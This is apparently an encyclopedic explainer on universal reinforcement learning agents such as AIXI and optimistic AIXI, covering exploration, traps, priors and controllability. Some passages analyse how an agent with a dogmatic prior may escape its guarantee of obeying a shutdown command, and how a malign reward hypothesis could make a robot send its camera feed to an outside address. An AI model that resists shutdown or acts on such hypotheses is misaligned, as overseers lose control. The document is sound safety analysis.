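# Exploration strategy and the safety and controllability of universal reinforcement learning agents

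## What a universal agent is, and why exploring can be dangerous

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. The classic programs of this kind each mastered one task. AlphaGo, for example, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 but could not play chess. A universal reinforcement learning agent is a mathematical model of an agent that can learn to act in any environment a computer could simulate. The central model is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Researchers have since built a family of agents around it that differ mostly in how they treat what they do not know. Some explore it, while others avoid it or leave unfamiliar decisions to a trusted human. This choice affects how well the agent performs, but it can also affect whether the agent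 does irreversible damage by trying things out and how far its designers can still steer or stop it.

### Actions, observations and rewards

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions move motors and send data over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The history is the complete record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible actions, for every history. Because the policy determines all of the agent's behavior, researchers rarely distinguish between an agent and its policy.

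An environment, likewise, is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for every history and action. Textbook reinforcement learning mostly deals with a simpler case, the Markov decision process, in which those probabilities depend only on the latest observation and action, so the agent can ignore everything older. A universal agent cannot assume this. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an environment that shows the agent nothing and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's action correctly labels the number of the current time step as "prime" or "composite". Other environments change permanently after a million steps, or react much later to something the agent did in its first minute.

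The agent and the environment affect each other only through actions, observations and rewards. Leike calls this the dualistic model. It fits a chess program better than a real machine, because a real machine is part of the world it acts on. Since the model separates the agent from the environment, it can represent the agent's destruction only as a certain kind of history, for instance one in which every later reward is 0.

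What the agent tries to maximise is value, the expected discounted sum of future rewards, scaled to the range of a single reward. For a policy π in an environment ν, after the history so far,

V(π, ν) = E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …] / (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + …)

where E is the expectation over the futures that π and ν produce together, and the γ's are discount weights with a finite sum. Dividing by that sum turns the value into a weighted average of rewards, so it always lies between 0 and 1, and a reward of 0.6 at every step for ever has the value 0.6 under any discounting. The most common choice is geometric: the weight of step t is γ to the power t, for some fixed γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, everything from 459 steps ahead onward carries less than one per cent of the weight. That distance is the agent's effective horizon (for a tolerance of one per cent), and the agent has almost no reason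 to care about what lies beyond it.

### Learning across every computable environment

An agent that knew the true environment would only have to plan. A universal agent has to find out where it is while it acts, and the standard way to model this is Bayesian. Take a countable class of candidate environments, give each candidate ν a positive weight w(ν), and predict with the weighted average of them all, the mixture

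ξ = Σ w(ν) ν

After each new percept (an observation together with its reward), the agent multiplies the weight of ν by the probability that ν gave to the percept, and divides by the probability that ξ gave to it. Suppose two candidates each have weight 0.5, and a reward of 1 has probability 0.9 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The mixture ξ then gives that reward probability 0.6. If the reward arrives, the first candidate's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75. If a candidate gave probability 0 to a percept that occurs, its weight falls to 0 and stays there.

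All this assumes that the true environment is in the class. Leike considers this a weak assumption when the class contains every computable environment. His reasons are that quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable theories, and that a finite volume with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information.

An infinite class still needs weights, and equal ones are impossible because they would add up to infinity. The universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, sets

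w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. It is a formal version of Occam's razor. An environment whose shortest description is ten bits longer than another's starts with 1/1024 of the other's weight, but no computable environment starts with zero. (The full theory uses a slightly larger class, which includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.) The length of a description depends on the language, here the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run every program. Changing the machine changes K by no more than a constant.

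AIXI is the policy that maximises V(π, ξ) when ξ has these weights. To pick an action, it works through the tree of possible futures. At each step, it averages over what the environment might return, weighted by ξ, and takes the best next action for each case. Because ξ shifts with every imagined percept, the plan already takes account of what each action would teach. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that it gets the highest average reward over all environments under the universal prior, but not the highest reward in each one. A different set of weights would make a different agent optimal.

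No computer can run AIXI, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given object. Leike shows that, in general, there is not even an algorithm that settles on AIXI's action if it runs for long enough. This is because two actions may have exactly the same value, and establishing that they do is harder than choosing between them. Such an algorithm does exist for an agent that accepts any action within some small margin of the best, though nobody can tell when its answer has become reliable. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a survey of the field by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, therefore presents AIXI and its relatives as models of rational behaviour, not as practical methods. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not specify how to build a combustion engine.

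The idealisation is useful for studying safety because it rules out limited computing power as a cause of accidents. If a danger remains in the ideal case, better machines are unlikely to remove it. The absence of a danger in the ideal case is weaker evidence that real systems are safe, because their limited memory and rough approximations can make them fail in ways that AIXI would not.

### Exploration and traps

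An agent exploits when it takes the action from which it currently expects the most reward. It explores when it takes an action to learn from the result. Some exploration is necessary because the agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Leike proves that a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, but this result covers only the policy the agent follows, so the agent may never try a far better one.

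Exploration and exploitation are not separate activities in AIXI. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI's planning rates an exploratory action highly whenever the information is likely to raise later rewards, and that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough. Aslanides and colleagues note that it can stop too early, so other designs add extra exploration.

An agent that explores gives up the reward it could have had in the meantime, which is a small loss if the experiment is short. It may also walk into a trap, a situation from which no later action can recover the value that was available before. More computing power does not solve this problem. Aslanides points out in *AIXIjs*, a website of interactive demonstrations, that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, since one could enumerate the whole game, but an agent in an unknown environment does not know in advance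 which actions lead into traps.

Most reinforcement learning research avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that "every mistake can be recovered from", as Cohen and colleagues put it. Authors differ on the exact condition. Cohen and colleagues require that some suitable policy leads from any state to any other with probability 1. Leike reserves the word for a stronger property, that every policy gets from any state to any other in finite expected time, and calls an environment in which some policy does so "weakly communicating". Both versions rule out permanent traps, so an agent can learn from even a disastrous mistake and carry on. Machado writes in lecture slides at the University of Alberta that an early decision in an ergodic Markov decision process can have only a temporary effect.

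Even in an ergodic environment, a temporary setback can last a long time. If the same agent, with γ = 0.99, falls into a pit that gives no reward and takes 459 steps to climb out of, it loses 99 per cent of its value at the moment it falls.

Cohen and colleagues object to assuming that the world is ergodic. They argue that an algorithm usually fails only slightly when it expects the wrong kind of statistical noise, but may fail catastrophically in the real world if it expects an ergodic one, because it disregards the possibility of catastrophe. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but its premise that many actions in the physical world are irreversible is hard to dispute.

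Without ergodicity, an agent may be unable to keep its regret (its shortfall against the best policy) low in every environment. Leike illustrates this with a pair of environments taken from Hutter. In one, action α leads to reward 0 forever and action β to reward 1 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. The agent has to choose at the first step, before it has seen anything. Whichever action it picks, it loses a full unit of reward at every step in one of the environments, so its regret there after m steps is m. If it chooses by tossing a coin, its expected regret is m/2 in each environment. A more intelligent agent would do no better, because it can learn which environment it is in only by making a choice it can't reverse.

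### The lever example

A small extension of this pair gives the agent a safe alternative and lets us compare designs on the same choice. An agent stands next to a lever and receives a reward of 0.6 per step as long as it leaves the lever alone. It can pull the lever once, and the pull is irreversible. From then on, it receives 1 at every step in one environment and 0 at every step in the other. The agent gives weight p to the environment with the good lever and 1 − p to the other.

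The agent can learn which environment is the true one only by pulling the lever. While it stays, both environments produce identical observations and rewards, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor and p keeps its prior value. Because the rewards are constant, discounting does not affect the values, which are 0.6 for staying forever and 1 or 0 for pulling, depending on the environment.

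Real decisions usually come with hints, such as a warning label or a chance to test something similar on a small scale. The lever example leaves out such hints to isolate how an agent handles uncertainty that it cannot safely reduce.

### Asymptotic optimality

If every agent must lose badly in some environment, a theory of learning needs a standard that an agent can meet. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2011. V* is the highest value that any policy could reach from the present history in the true environment, and the gap is the difference between V* and the value of the agent's own policy. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap shrinks to zero over time with probability 1 in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero. Leike adds asymptotic optimality in mean, which requires the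 expected gap to shrink to zero.

The weak form allows an agent to keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become rare. In Leike's example, an agent has two slot machines, one paying 1 and the other 0, and plays the bad machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It makes only 20 mistakes in its first million steps, and the average gap approaches zero. But the gap at each mistake never falls below 1 − γ, so the agent does not meet the strong form.

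Both forms measure value from the history already reached, so they don't count what the agent could have had if it had acted differently earlier. The lever example shows how this affects the scoring.

| What the agent does | Lever | Its value from then on | Best value still available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays for ever | good | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Stays for ever | bad | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Has pulled | good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
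| Has pulled | bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that has pulled the bad lever has lost everything, but its score is perfect because no policy could do better from where it now stands. Cohen and colleagues remark drily that an agent in a trap "is (finally) acting optimally". The agent falls short of the best policy only when it lives comfortably but hasn't pulled a lever that would have made it better off. Leike concludes that the standard gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and Cohen and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about the environment, meeting the standard leads to destruction or incapacity.

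Leike argues for keeping asymptotic optimality as a standard because the alternatives are worse. In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some, so this test can't distinguish between policies. Maximizing value under a prior depends on the choice of prior. Guaranteeing that regret grows more slowly than time is impossible when environments can contain traps. Asymptotic optimality is attainable and doesn't depend on a prior, but it puts no limit on how badly the agent may behave during any finite period, however long.

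### Safety and controllability

A performance standard that ignores traps does not measure safety, so safety needs its own definition. Here, an agent is safe if it does not enter traps or cause events that its designer or mentor would never cause. Controllability is the extent to which the designers can set, redirect, correct or stop what the agent does.

An agent can be safe without being controllable, or the reverse. An agent that sits beside a fatal lever forever without pulling it does no harm, but if no change in its rewards could alter its behaviour, nobody controls it in any useful sense. Another agent may respond promptly to every change in its rewards and still pull the lever, because it receives the reward that would have revealed the danger only after the pull.

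Designers can influence such an agent at several points. Before it starts, they choose its prior, which in the lever example is the number p. While it runs, they can shape its behaviour through the reward, for example by setting the reward for staying to 0.6 instead of 0.9. Future rewards influence the agent only through its predictions of them, so this method works only as well as the agent predicts them.

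The remaining methods bypass the agent's own judgement. A mentor is a trusted human or policy that can choose actions for the agent, and the agent defers when it lets the mentor choose. Cohen and colleagues construct an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor may know what the lever does, or may simply avoid unmarked levers. In an interruption, an operator overrides the agent's action or halts the agent. This can prevent a pull at the last moment if the operator notices in time and the agent has not learned to pull the lever before the operator can intervene.

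## AIXI: exploration decided by the prior

AIXI explores only as part of its planning, so it chooses a plan with an experiment only if the reward the experiment may uncover, weighted by its probability, exceeds the expected loss from trying it. At the start, both estimates come entirely from the prior. Experience usually corrects the prior, but in some decisions, including the lever, it never does.

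### AIXI at the lever

Staying forever is worth 0.6. Pulling is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so AIXI pulls if p is above 0.6 and stays if p is below it. (At exactly 0.6, both actions are optimal.) Postponing the pull gains nothing, because no information arrives in the meantime, and a plan to pull later has a value somewhere between 0.6 and p.

Suppose p is 0.5. AIXI stays, which leaves p unchanged, so it stays at every later step too. If the lever is good, AIXI forgoes 0.4 per step forever and never finds out. Now suppose p is 0.7. AIXI pulls the lever at the first step and accepts a 30 per cent chance of receiving nothing ever again, because the expected reward from pulling is 0.7 per step and staying gives only 0.6.

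AIXI explores much more readily if it can undo a mistake. Suppose the agent can release the lever after one step and return to its reward of 0.6, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the lever is bad, the agent loses only one step's reward, which leaves a value of 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. Trying the lever is therefore worth p + 0.594(1 − p), which exceeds 0.6 when p is above about 0.015. If the choice were irreversible, p would have to be above 0.6.

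Experience can also make AIXI give up on an action it once had reason to try. Cohen and colleagues construct a small example with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent puts half its prior weight on one model and spreads the other half over an infinite list of models numbered from 0, giving model i a weight of 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)). All the models from number 100 onward together get less than half a per cent of the prior weight. This agent has to explore early on. But if it tries the uncertain action at step 100 or later and gets a reward of 0, another attempt is too unlikely to succeed to justify the reward the agent would lose by trying.

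### Why a Bayesian agent stops too early

Hutter originally conjectured that AIXI would still learn well enough to be weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including those with random outcomes (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011, *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*). Orseau (2010) disproved this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. His proof covers every agent with a static prior, meaning an agent that sets its weights at the start and then changes them only by Bayes' rule.

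For any class that contains all computable environments, and any positive weights on it, the theorem guarantees that the class contains an environment in which the gap between the best available value and the agent's own value is exactly 1/2 at every step from some t₀ onward. Because this gap never shrinks, its average does not converge to zero, so the agent fails the weak standard as well as the strong one. Lattimore and Hutter note that the result already holds for deterministic computable environments, so it does not depend on random outcomes.

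Leike's compact version of the proof starts with an environment μ that offers two actions. The first gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves the agent where it is. The second sends the agent on a detour that gives no reward and then returns it to the start. A detour that begins at step t lasts until no more than 1/t of the discounted weight remains, so later detours are longer. With γ = 0.99, a detour takes about 459 steps if it begins at step 100 and about 688 if it begins at step 1,000.

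Now suppose that a Bayesian agent in μ takes the detour infinitely often. Each time it leaves, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t, which approaches zero. The agent's estimates of its own policy's value converge to the truth, so they must also approach zero at these departures. However, because μ is deterministic and true, it assigned probability 1 to everything that has happened, and its weight never falls below the prior weight w(μ). In μ the agent could always get 1/2 by staying put, so it always estimates that its best plan is worth at least w(μ)/2. This is a contradiction, so the agent must stop taking the detour after some finite step t₀.

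If w(μ) is 1/1024, for instance, the agent always estimates that its best plan is worth at least 1/2048. If its estimates were perfectly accurate, it could not start a detour after step 2,048. In practice, its estimates take time to become accurate, and the proof gives no general value for t₀.

The last step is to construct a second environment that is identical to μ until t₀, after the agent has stopped exploring, and rewards exploration from then on, so that the best available value is 1. The agent has seen exactly what it would have seen in μ, so it acts the same way and receives 1/2 forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". An infinite class always contains some environment where the higher reward requires the experiment the agent has just given up.

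The environment μ contains no traps, so the agent can recover from every detour. It stops exploring because each detour loses nearly all the reward available within its effective horizon. Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, since researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents handle exploration and exploitation in a principled way. AIXI does so by maximising expected value under its prior, but this is a different goal from eventually doing well in every environment.

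Bayesian agents do learn to act optimally in some narrower settings. Leike describes a result by Hutter for ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, provided that the effective horizon keeps growing. A fixed number of steps is enough to explore such an environment to any desired confidence, and that number becomes a negligible fraction of the growing horizon. Under geometric discounting, the horizon has a fixed length and the guarantee no longer holds. Leike also notes that a Bayesian agent can learn from another policy's exploration. If that policy explores enough, the Bayesian agent's value approaches the optimum on the history it generates.

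### Priors that make AIXI indifferent or dogmatic

Orseau's theorem concerns AIXI's long-run behaviour under any prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) asked how badly a particular prior can affect AIXI, and found that it can determine the agent's behaviour from the first step. Their priors are all universal, meaning that they give every computable environment positive weight, and differ only in the universal Turing machine used to measure description length.

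For pure prediction, the choice of universal Turing machine changes the number of errors on a computable sequence by at most a constant, because the predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. If an agent's prior is wrong about an action it never takes, nothing it observes will correct the mistake.

Leike and Hutter's first example, the indifference prior, applies to an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps, m. They build a machine on which every program begins with a string of m bits. The machine uses this string to alter the agent's actions before passing them on. A 1 flips the action at that step and a 0 leaves it alone. With two steps and two possible actions, the strings are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Together they turn any pair of actions the agent chooses into each of the four possible pairs exactly once. The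 strings have equal weight, so the predicted rewards are the same for every choice. Every policy is then optimal for AIXI, and its behavior depends on how its designers told it to break ties. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime. The effect also vanishes if the designers extend the lifetime without changing the machine.

The second example, the dogmatic prior, needs no fixed lifetime. Choose any computable policy π, sensible or absurd, and a small number ε. Leike and Hutter define a punishing environment ρ, which behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. At the first deviation, ρ switches to a reward of 0 forever. The new prior combines the two:

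ξ′ = ½ρ + (ε/2)ξ

The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows. ρ and ξ give the same probability to everything that happens as long as the agent follows π, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ρ and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

Take ε = 0.05 and a mediocre policy with a value of 0.3. The agent gives a weight of about 0.952 to the punishing environment and 0.048 to the ordinary mixture. Deviating from the policy has a value of 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the mixture, so its expected value is at most about 0.048. Following the policy has an expected value of 0.3, so AIXI follows it. The weights are the same at the next step, so AIXI makes the same choice. As long as it expects 0.3 from the policy, it will follow it forever, even if the true environment doesn't punish deviation and any other action would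 give a reward of 1 at every step.

The theorem's guarantee that the agent will follow the policy holds only while the policy's expected value stays above ε. If ε is 0.05 and the expected value falls below that, the agent has little to lose by deviating and may do so.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform worse than chance. Leike and Hutter consider a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly. Random guessing would average 1/2 per bit, but an AIXI whose prior is dogmatic about this policy keeps following it and averages 1/3. A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI keep playing any slot machine whose expected reward is above zero. An agent that maximizes only the next reward avoids the problem in the prediction task, because the prospect of later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

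A bias this strong does not require an elaborate prior. Leike and Hutter measure the distance between two universal machines by the number of extra bits needed to run one machine's programs on the other. Running the original machine's programs on the dogmatic one with ε = 0.05 takes at most 5 extra bits. The reverse takes enough bits to describe the original machine, the policy and ε, up to a constant, so a simple policy such as "do nothing" adds few bits.

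Limiting AIXI's computing power can add a further weakness. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version, acts only on programs that it can prove do not overstate their own value. Leike constructs a universal machine that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic alongside every program and produces an impossible value if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the machine behaves like the original machine. But arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't verify any program and never acts. Leike calls this the Gödel prior, after Kurt Gödel's theorem on the limits of proof.

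### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Before these results, one of the main claims for AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter proved in a few steps that every other policy is too. If a policy A were not Pareto optimal, some policy B would do at least as well in every environment and better in one. There would then be a first history at which the two policies act differently and B gains by it. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. B does worse than A there, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if A is not, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action. Every policy has such environments, so even a policy that walks into the nearest trap is Pareto optimal.

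Legg–Hutter intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest if the priors differ. To show how much the score can depend on the prior, Leike and Hutter use one that gives weight 0.999 to an environment where one first action leads to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever. A deterministic policy's first action then determines whether it scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. Leike and Hutter also show that any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some universal prior.

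Since Orseau had already ruled out asymptotic optimality, Leike and Hutter conclude that any optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the prior. They still allow that AIXI may serve as a gold standard, but only as a relative theory. Their criticism does not apply to Genewein and colleagues' description, that no agent achieves a higher expected reward under the universal prior, because it specifies the prior. That description implies that AIXI acts consistently on its initial weights, but leaves open whether those weights suit the world it acts in.

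### The prior as a means of control

A dogmatic prior appears to let a designer choose how AIXI behaves. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI perform within any chosen margin of that policy in every environment. To get an agent that leaves levers alone, a designer could set π to "stay", and AIXI would stay for any reward well above ε.

A designer who can write down a complete and satisfactory policy has little use for AIXI, though. A more useful version would forbid certain actions and leave the rest to the agent's planning. The same construction works here if ρ punishes only the actions on a list. AIXI will avoid those actions as long as some permitted plan is worth more than ε, since the two environments are again identical until the first forbidden action. The difficulty is in specifying the list. It has to be a computable test on histories,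 so the designer must define harm in terms of motor commands and camera images, which is much harder than forbidding one lever.

The guarantee can also fail at shutdown. Suppose the chosen policy includes switching the agent off on command, and the agent treats being off as a reward of 0 forever. When the command arrives, the value of obeying drops to 0, which is below ε, so the theorem no longer guarantees obedience. The designer would have to make the agent expect enough reward after shutdown to keep the policy's value above ε.

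The same mechanism works against the designer when the prior is dogmatic by accident. Two AIXIs, one with p = 0.5 and the other with p = 0.04, both leave the lever alone for a reward of 0.6, so the designer cannot tell them apart by watching them. If the designer then wants the lever pulled and lowers the reward for staying to 0.3, the first agent pulls it but the second still does not. To get the second agent to pull, the designer must cut the reward for staying below 0.04. Promising a large reward for pulling works only if the promise changes the agent's prediction, and under a dogmatic prior the agent already expects the promise to be broken.

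An operator could still intervene by forcing the agent to deviate once. If the agent then receives any reward above 0, the punishing environment's weight falls to 0 permanently, because that environment gave such a reward probability 0. Leike and Hutter's dogma is permanent only because the agent never tests it. This remedy requires the operator to suspect the false belief and to be sure that the forced action is harmless, but the operator may not know whether pulling a lever is harmless.

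Some of AIXI's false beliefs may concern its reward, because it has to infer where the reward comes from, like any other fact about the environment. A reply to the essay *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* argues that a malign hypothesis with too much prior weight could make AIXI believe persistently in a "deranged reward-generating mechanism". For example, a robot whose supervisor rewards it for good work might consider two hypotheses. One is that the supervisor decides the reward. The other is that the reward will stop forever unless the robot sends a copy of its camera feed to some address every hour. If the second hypothesis starts with most of the weight, the robot sends the feed and the rewards continue, which both hypotheses predicted equally well. To the supervisor, the robot seems to be pursuing a strange goal of its own, although it is still maximising the reward it expects.

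A hypothesis loses weight whenever it wrongly predicts what the agent experiences, so a false one can last in this way only if it is right about the agent's present course and wrong about the alternatives. So far, the reply shows only that the theory permits this. It does not show that any natural choice of universal machine would give such a hypothesis enough weight to matter.

### Whether it is reasonable to stop

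An agent that stops exploring may be acting sensibly in a dangerous world. Cohen and colleagues, who regard exploration as fundamentally dangerous, observe that AIXI may at some point decide, based on its prior and its observations, that further exploration is not worth the risk. On this view, Orseau's theorem describes a strength of AIXI. The obvious fix is to add extra exploration, but Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp, an agent that does this, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends added exploration as a remedy for bad priors.

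A weakness of this defence is that danger alone does not make AIXI stop exploring. AIXI is cautious only where its prior gives enough weight to disaster. In Orseau's environment, where nothing is dangerous, it stops because the detours would sacrifice too much reward, yet it pulls a dangerous lever with p = 0.7. Even if that probability is perfectly calibrated, 30 per cent of the agents that face this choice end up with nothing forever.

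Very small changes in the prior can decide whether AIXI pulls the lever. Suppose the two lever environments have descriptions of equal length. Then p is 0.5 and AIXI stays. If the description of the good lever is one bit shorter, its weight doubles relative to the other, p rises to 2/3, and AIXI pulls. A change of universal machine can easily shift the lengths by more than one bit. The objection that dogmatic priors are unnatural doesn't apply here, because the example doesn't use a contrived dogma.

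Nobody has found a principled way to choose the universal machine. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's search for a stationary distribution over universal machines, based on how easily they simulate one another. He found that none exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that can easily simulate a reference machine and be simulated by it, but someone then has to choose the reference machine. In *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, an online discussion of the result, one participant suggests that even without a single correct prior there might be a "right prior for me" that designers could extract and build in, but gives no method for doing so. Using several priors at once reduces the dependence on any one of them, but someone still has to choose the set.

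Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. This should help when the data includes the consequences of actions that the agent would not take by itself. In the lever example, the data would have to include what happened to someone who pulled a lever.

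## Optimistic AIXI: acting on the most favourable prior

If no universal machine is the right one, a designer can give the agent several priors instead of one. The agent then needs a rule for acting when the priors disagree. Averaging them would not help much, because the average is another prior and the agent would be AIXI again. In *Optimistic AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) proposed that the agent act on whichever prior is most favourable. They expected this to make the choice of prior less arbitrary and to reduce AIXI's tendency to stop exploring too early. They worked out the full theory in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015).

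### The rule and its axioms

Let Ξ be a finite set of priors, each one a mixture ξ of the kind AIXI uses. The optimist follows the policy

π° = argmax over π of ( max over ξ in Ξ of V(π, ξ) )

Optimistic AIXI has a set of priors and works out the best plan and its value under each one. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest value, updates all the priors on the result by Bayes' rule, and repeats the process. With only one prior in the set, this is AIXI. The set can also contain single candidate environments instead of mixtures, in which case the agent has to discard the ones that its experience contradicts.

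The rule breaks a standard axiom of rational choice. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) derives AIXI's way of deciding from axioms about bets, where the agent only has to judge whether it prefers a bet to a guaranteed payoff of zero. Under one of these axioms, symmetry, the agent accepts a bet exactly when it is willing to reject the reverse bet. An agent that satisfies symmetry, accepts sums of acceptable bets and takes any sure profit must behave as if it had a single set of probabilities.

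The optimistic version drops half of the symmetry, so an agent that rejects a bet must still accept the reverse, but it may accept both sides. The other axioms apply to rejection, so the agent must reject sure losses and the sum of any two bets it rejects. Sunehag and Hutter prove that such an agent behaves as if it had a set of probability distributions and accepted any bet with a positive expected value under at least one of them.

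In the lever example, pulling rather than staying is a bet that wins 0.4 per step if the lever is good and loses 0.6 if it is bad. Its expected value is p − 0.6, where p is the probability that the lever is good. With two priors, p = 0.1 and p = 0.7, an optimist accepts this bet because its expected value is positive under the second prior, and accepts the reverse bet because its expected value is positive under the first. If a bookmaker charged 0.05 for each bet, the optimist would still accept both and would lose 0.1 in total whether the lever is good or bad.

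Sunehag and Hutter reply that an agent acting in sequence takes bets one at a time, so others may not be able to exploit it in this way. They also argue that when an agent sees a bet's outcome only after accepting it, accepting bets is the only way to learn, and the agent can use what it learns early to earn more later. Economists had already used sets of priors to describe cautious decision makers, who judge each option by its worst case. By Sunehag and Hutter's argument, caution makes sense for someone who only predicts, but an agent that has to generate its own experience needs to take risks.

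### How optimism produces exploration

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) starts with a finite class of deterministic environments, where the mechanism is easiest to see. The agent picks the environment in which it could earn the most reward and follows the best policy for it until an observation or reward contradicts that environment. It then removes every contradicted environment and picks again. Suppose the agent can press one of three buttons at each step, and considers four environments possible.

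| Environment | Button A | Button B | Button C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If environment 4 is the true one, the agent presses B, expecting 0.9, and gets 0.3. This rules out environments 1 and 2. It then presses C, expecting 0.7, gets 0.2, and presses A from then on. If environment 1 is the true one, the agent presses B forever and never finds out what C does. It may be acting on environment 2, which is false, but it loses no reward because B is the best button in both.

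The proof of optimality follows the same reasoning. If the agent does not receive the rewards it expects, this contradicts its chosen environment. A finite class allows only finitely many contradictions, so from some step on the chosen environment correctly predicts what the agent sees, including its rewards. These rewards are at least as high as any available in the true environment, because the true environment was in the class throughout and the agent chose the most favourable one.

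Optimistic agents explore selectively, trying an option to find out whether it is as good as it might be, but not just to learn how bad it is. Sunehag and Hutter compare an option with a return between 0 and 0.3 with another between 0.7 and 0.8. Some algorithms with phases of pure exploration would try the first because it is more uncertain, even though its best case is below the other's worst case. An optimist would ignore it. However, an optimist would prefer an option between 0.2 and 0.85 to the one between 0.7 and 0.8, because its highest possible return is greater. A Bayesian who considered all values in each range equally likely would expect 0.525 from that option and 0.75 from the safer one.

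### Short horizons and recoverable mistakes

AIXI already accounts for the value of information when it plans, so it's not obvious why it would need more exploration. Sunehag and Hutter answer that real agents can't plan as far ahead as their designers would like. They point to Joel Veness and colleagues' approximation of AIXI, which played games such as Pac-Man. With a discount factor of 0.99999, rewards some 100,000 steps away would matter, but searching that far at every move is infeasible, so the program looked ahead only to the end of the current episode. An agent like this always exploits, because most of what it could learn would bring rewards beyond its horizon. Veness and colleagues made up for this by adding random moves.

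One of Sunehag and Hutter's examples puts the agent at the left end of a line of six places. It receives 0 per step at the first place and −1 at each of the next four. At the sixth it receives +1 or −1, depending on which of two equally weighted environments is true. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the sixth place and staying there yields a discounted total of about 3.1 if that place is good. If it is bad, the agent walks out and back, receiving −1 nine times, which totals about −6.1. The average is −1.5, so AIXI never leaves the first place.

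An optimist that treats the two environments as separate hypotheses compares 3.1 with 0 and sets off. At worst, it is back where it started after ten steps and never makes the trip again. AIXI calculates that this is a poor gamble, but a designer who cares about the total over a million steps would risk nine points for an even chance of almost a million. The optimist is the better design in environments of this kind because optimism corrects for the agent's short horizon and loses little reward, since the agent can always walk back.

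Sunehag and Hutter mention that AIXI can also be made to explore by adding to its mixture a third environment in which the sixth place gives an enormous reward. This environment can be entirely fictional, as long as it raises the expected value of walking there enough that the agent goes.

### What the guarantees cover

For a finite class of deterministic environments that contains the true one, Sunehag and Hutter also limit the number of mistakes. An error here is a step at which the agent's policy falls short of the best available value by more than ε. On the scale from 0 to 1, the number of errors is at most

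(|M| − 1) × ln(1/ε) / (1 − γ)

where |M| is the number of environments in the class. An error can occur only shortly before a contradiction, because otherwise the agent collects what it expected for long enough to be within ε of the optimum. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, "shortly" means about 460 steps. A class of 1,000 environments therefore allows at most about 460,000 errors over the agent's whole life.

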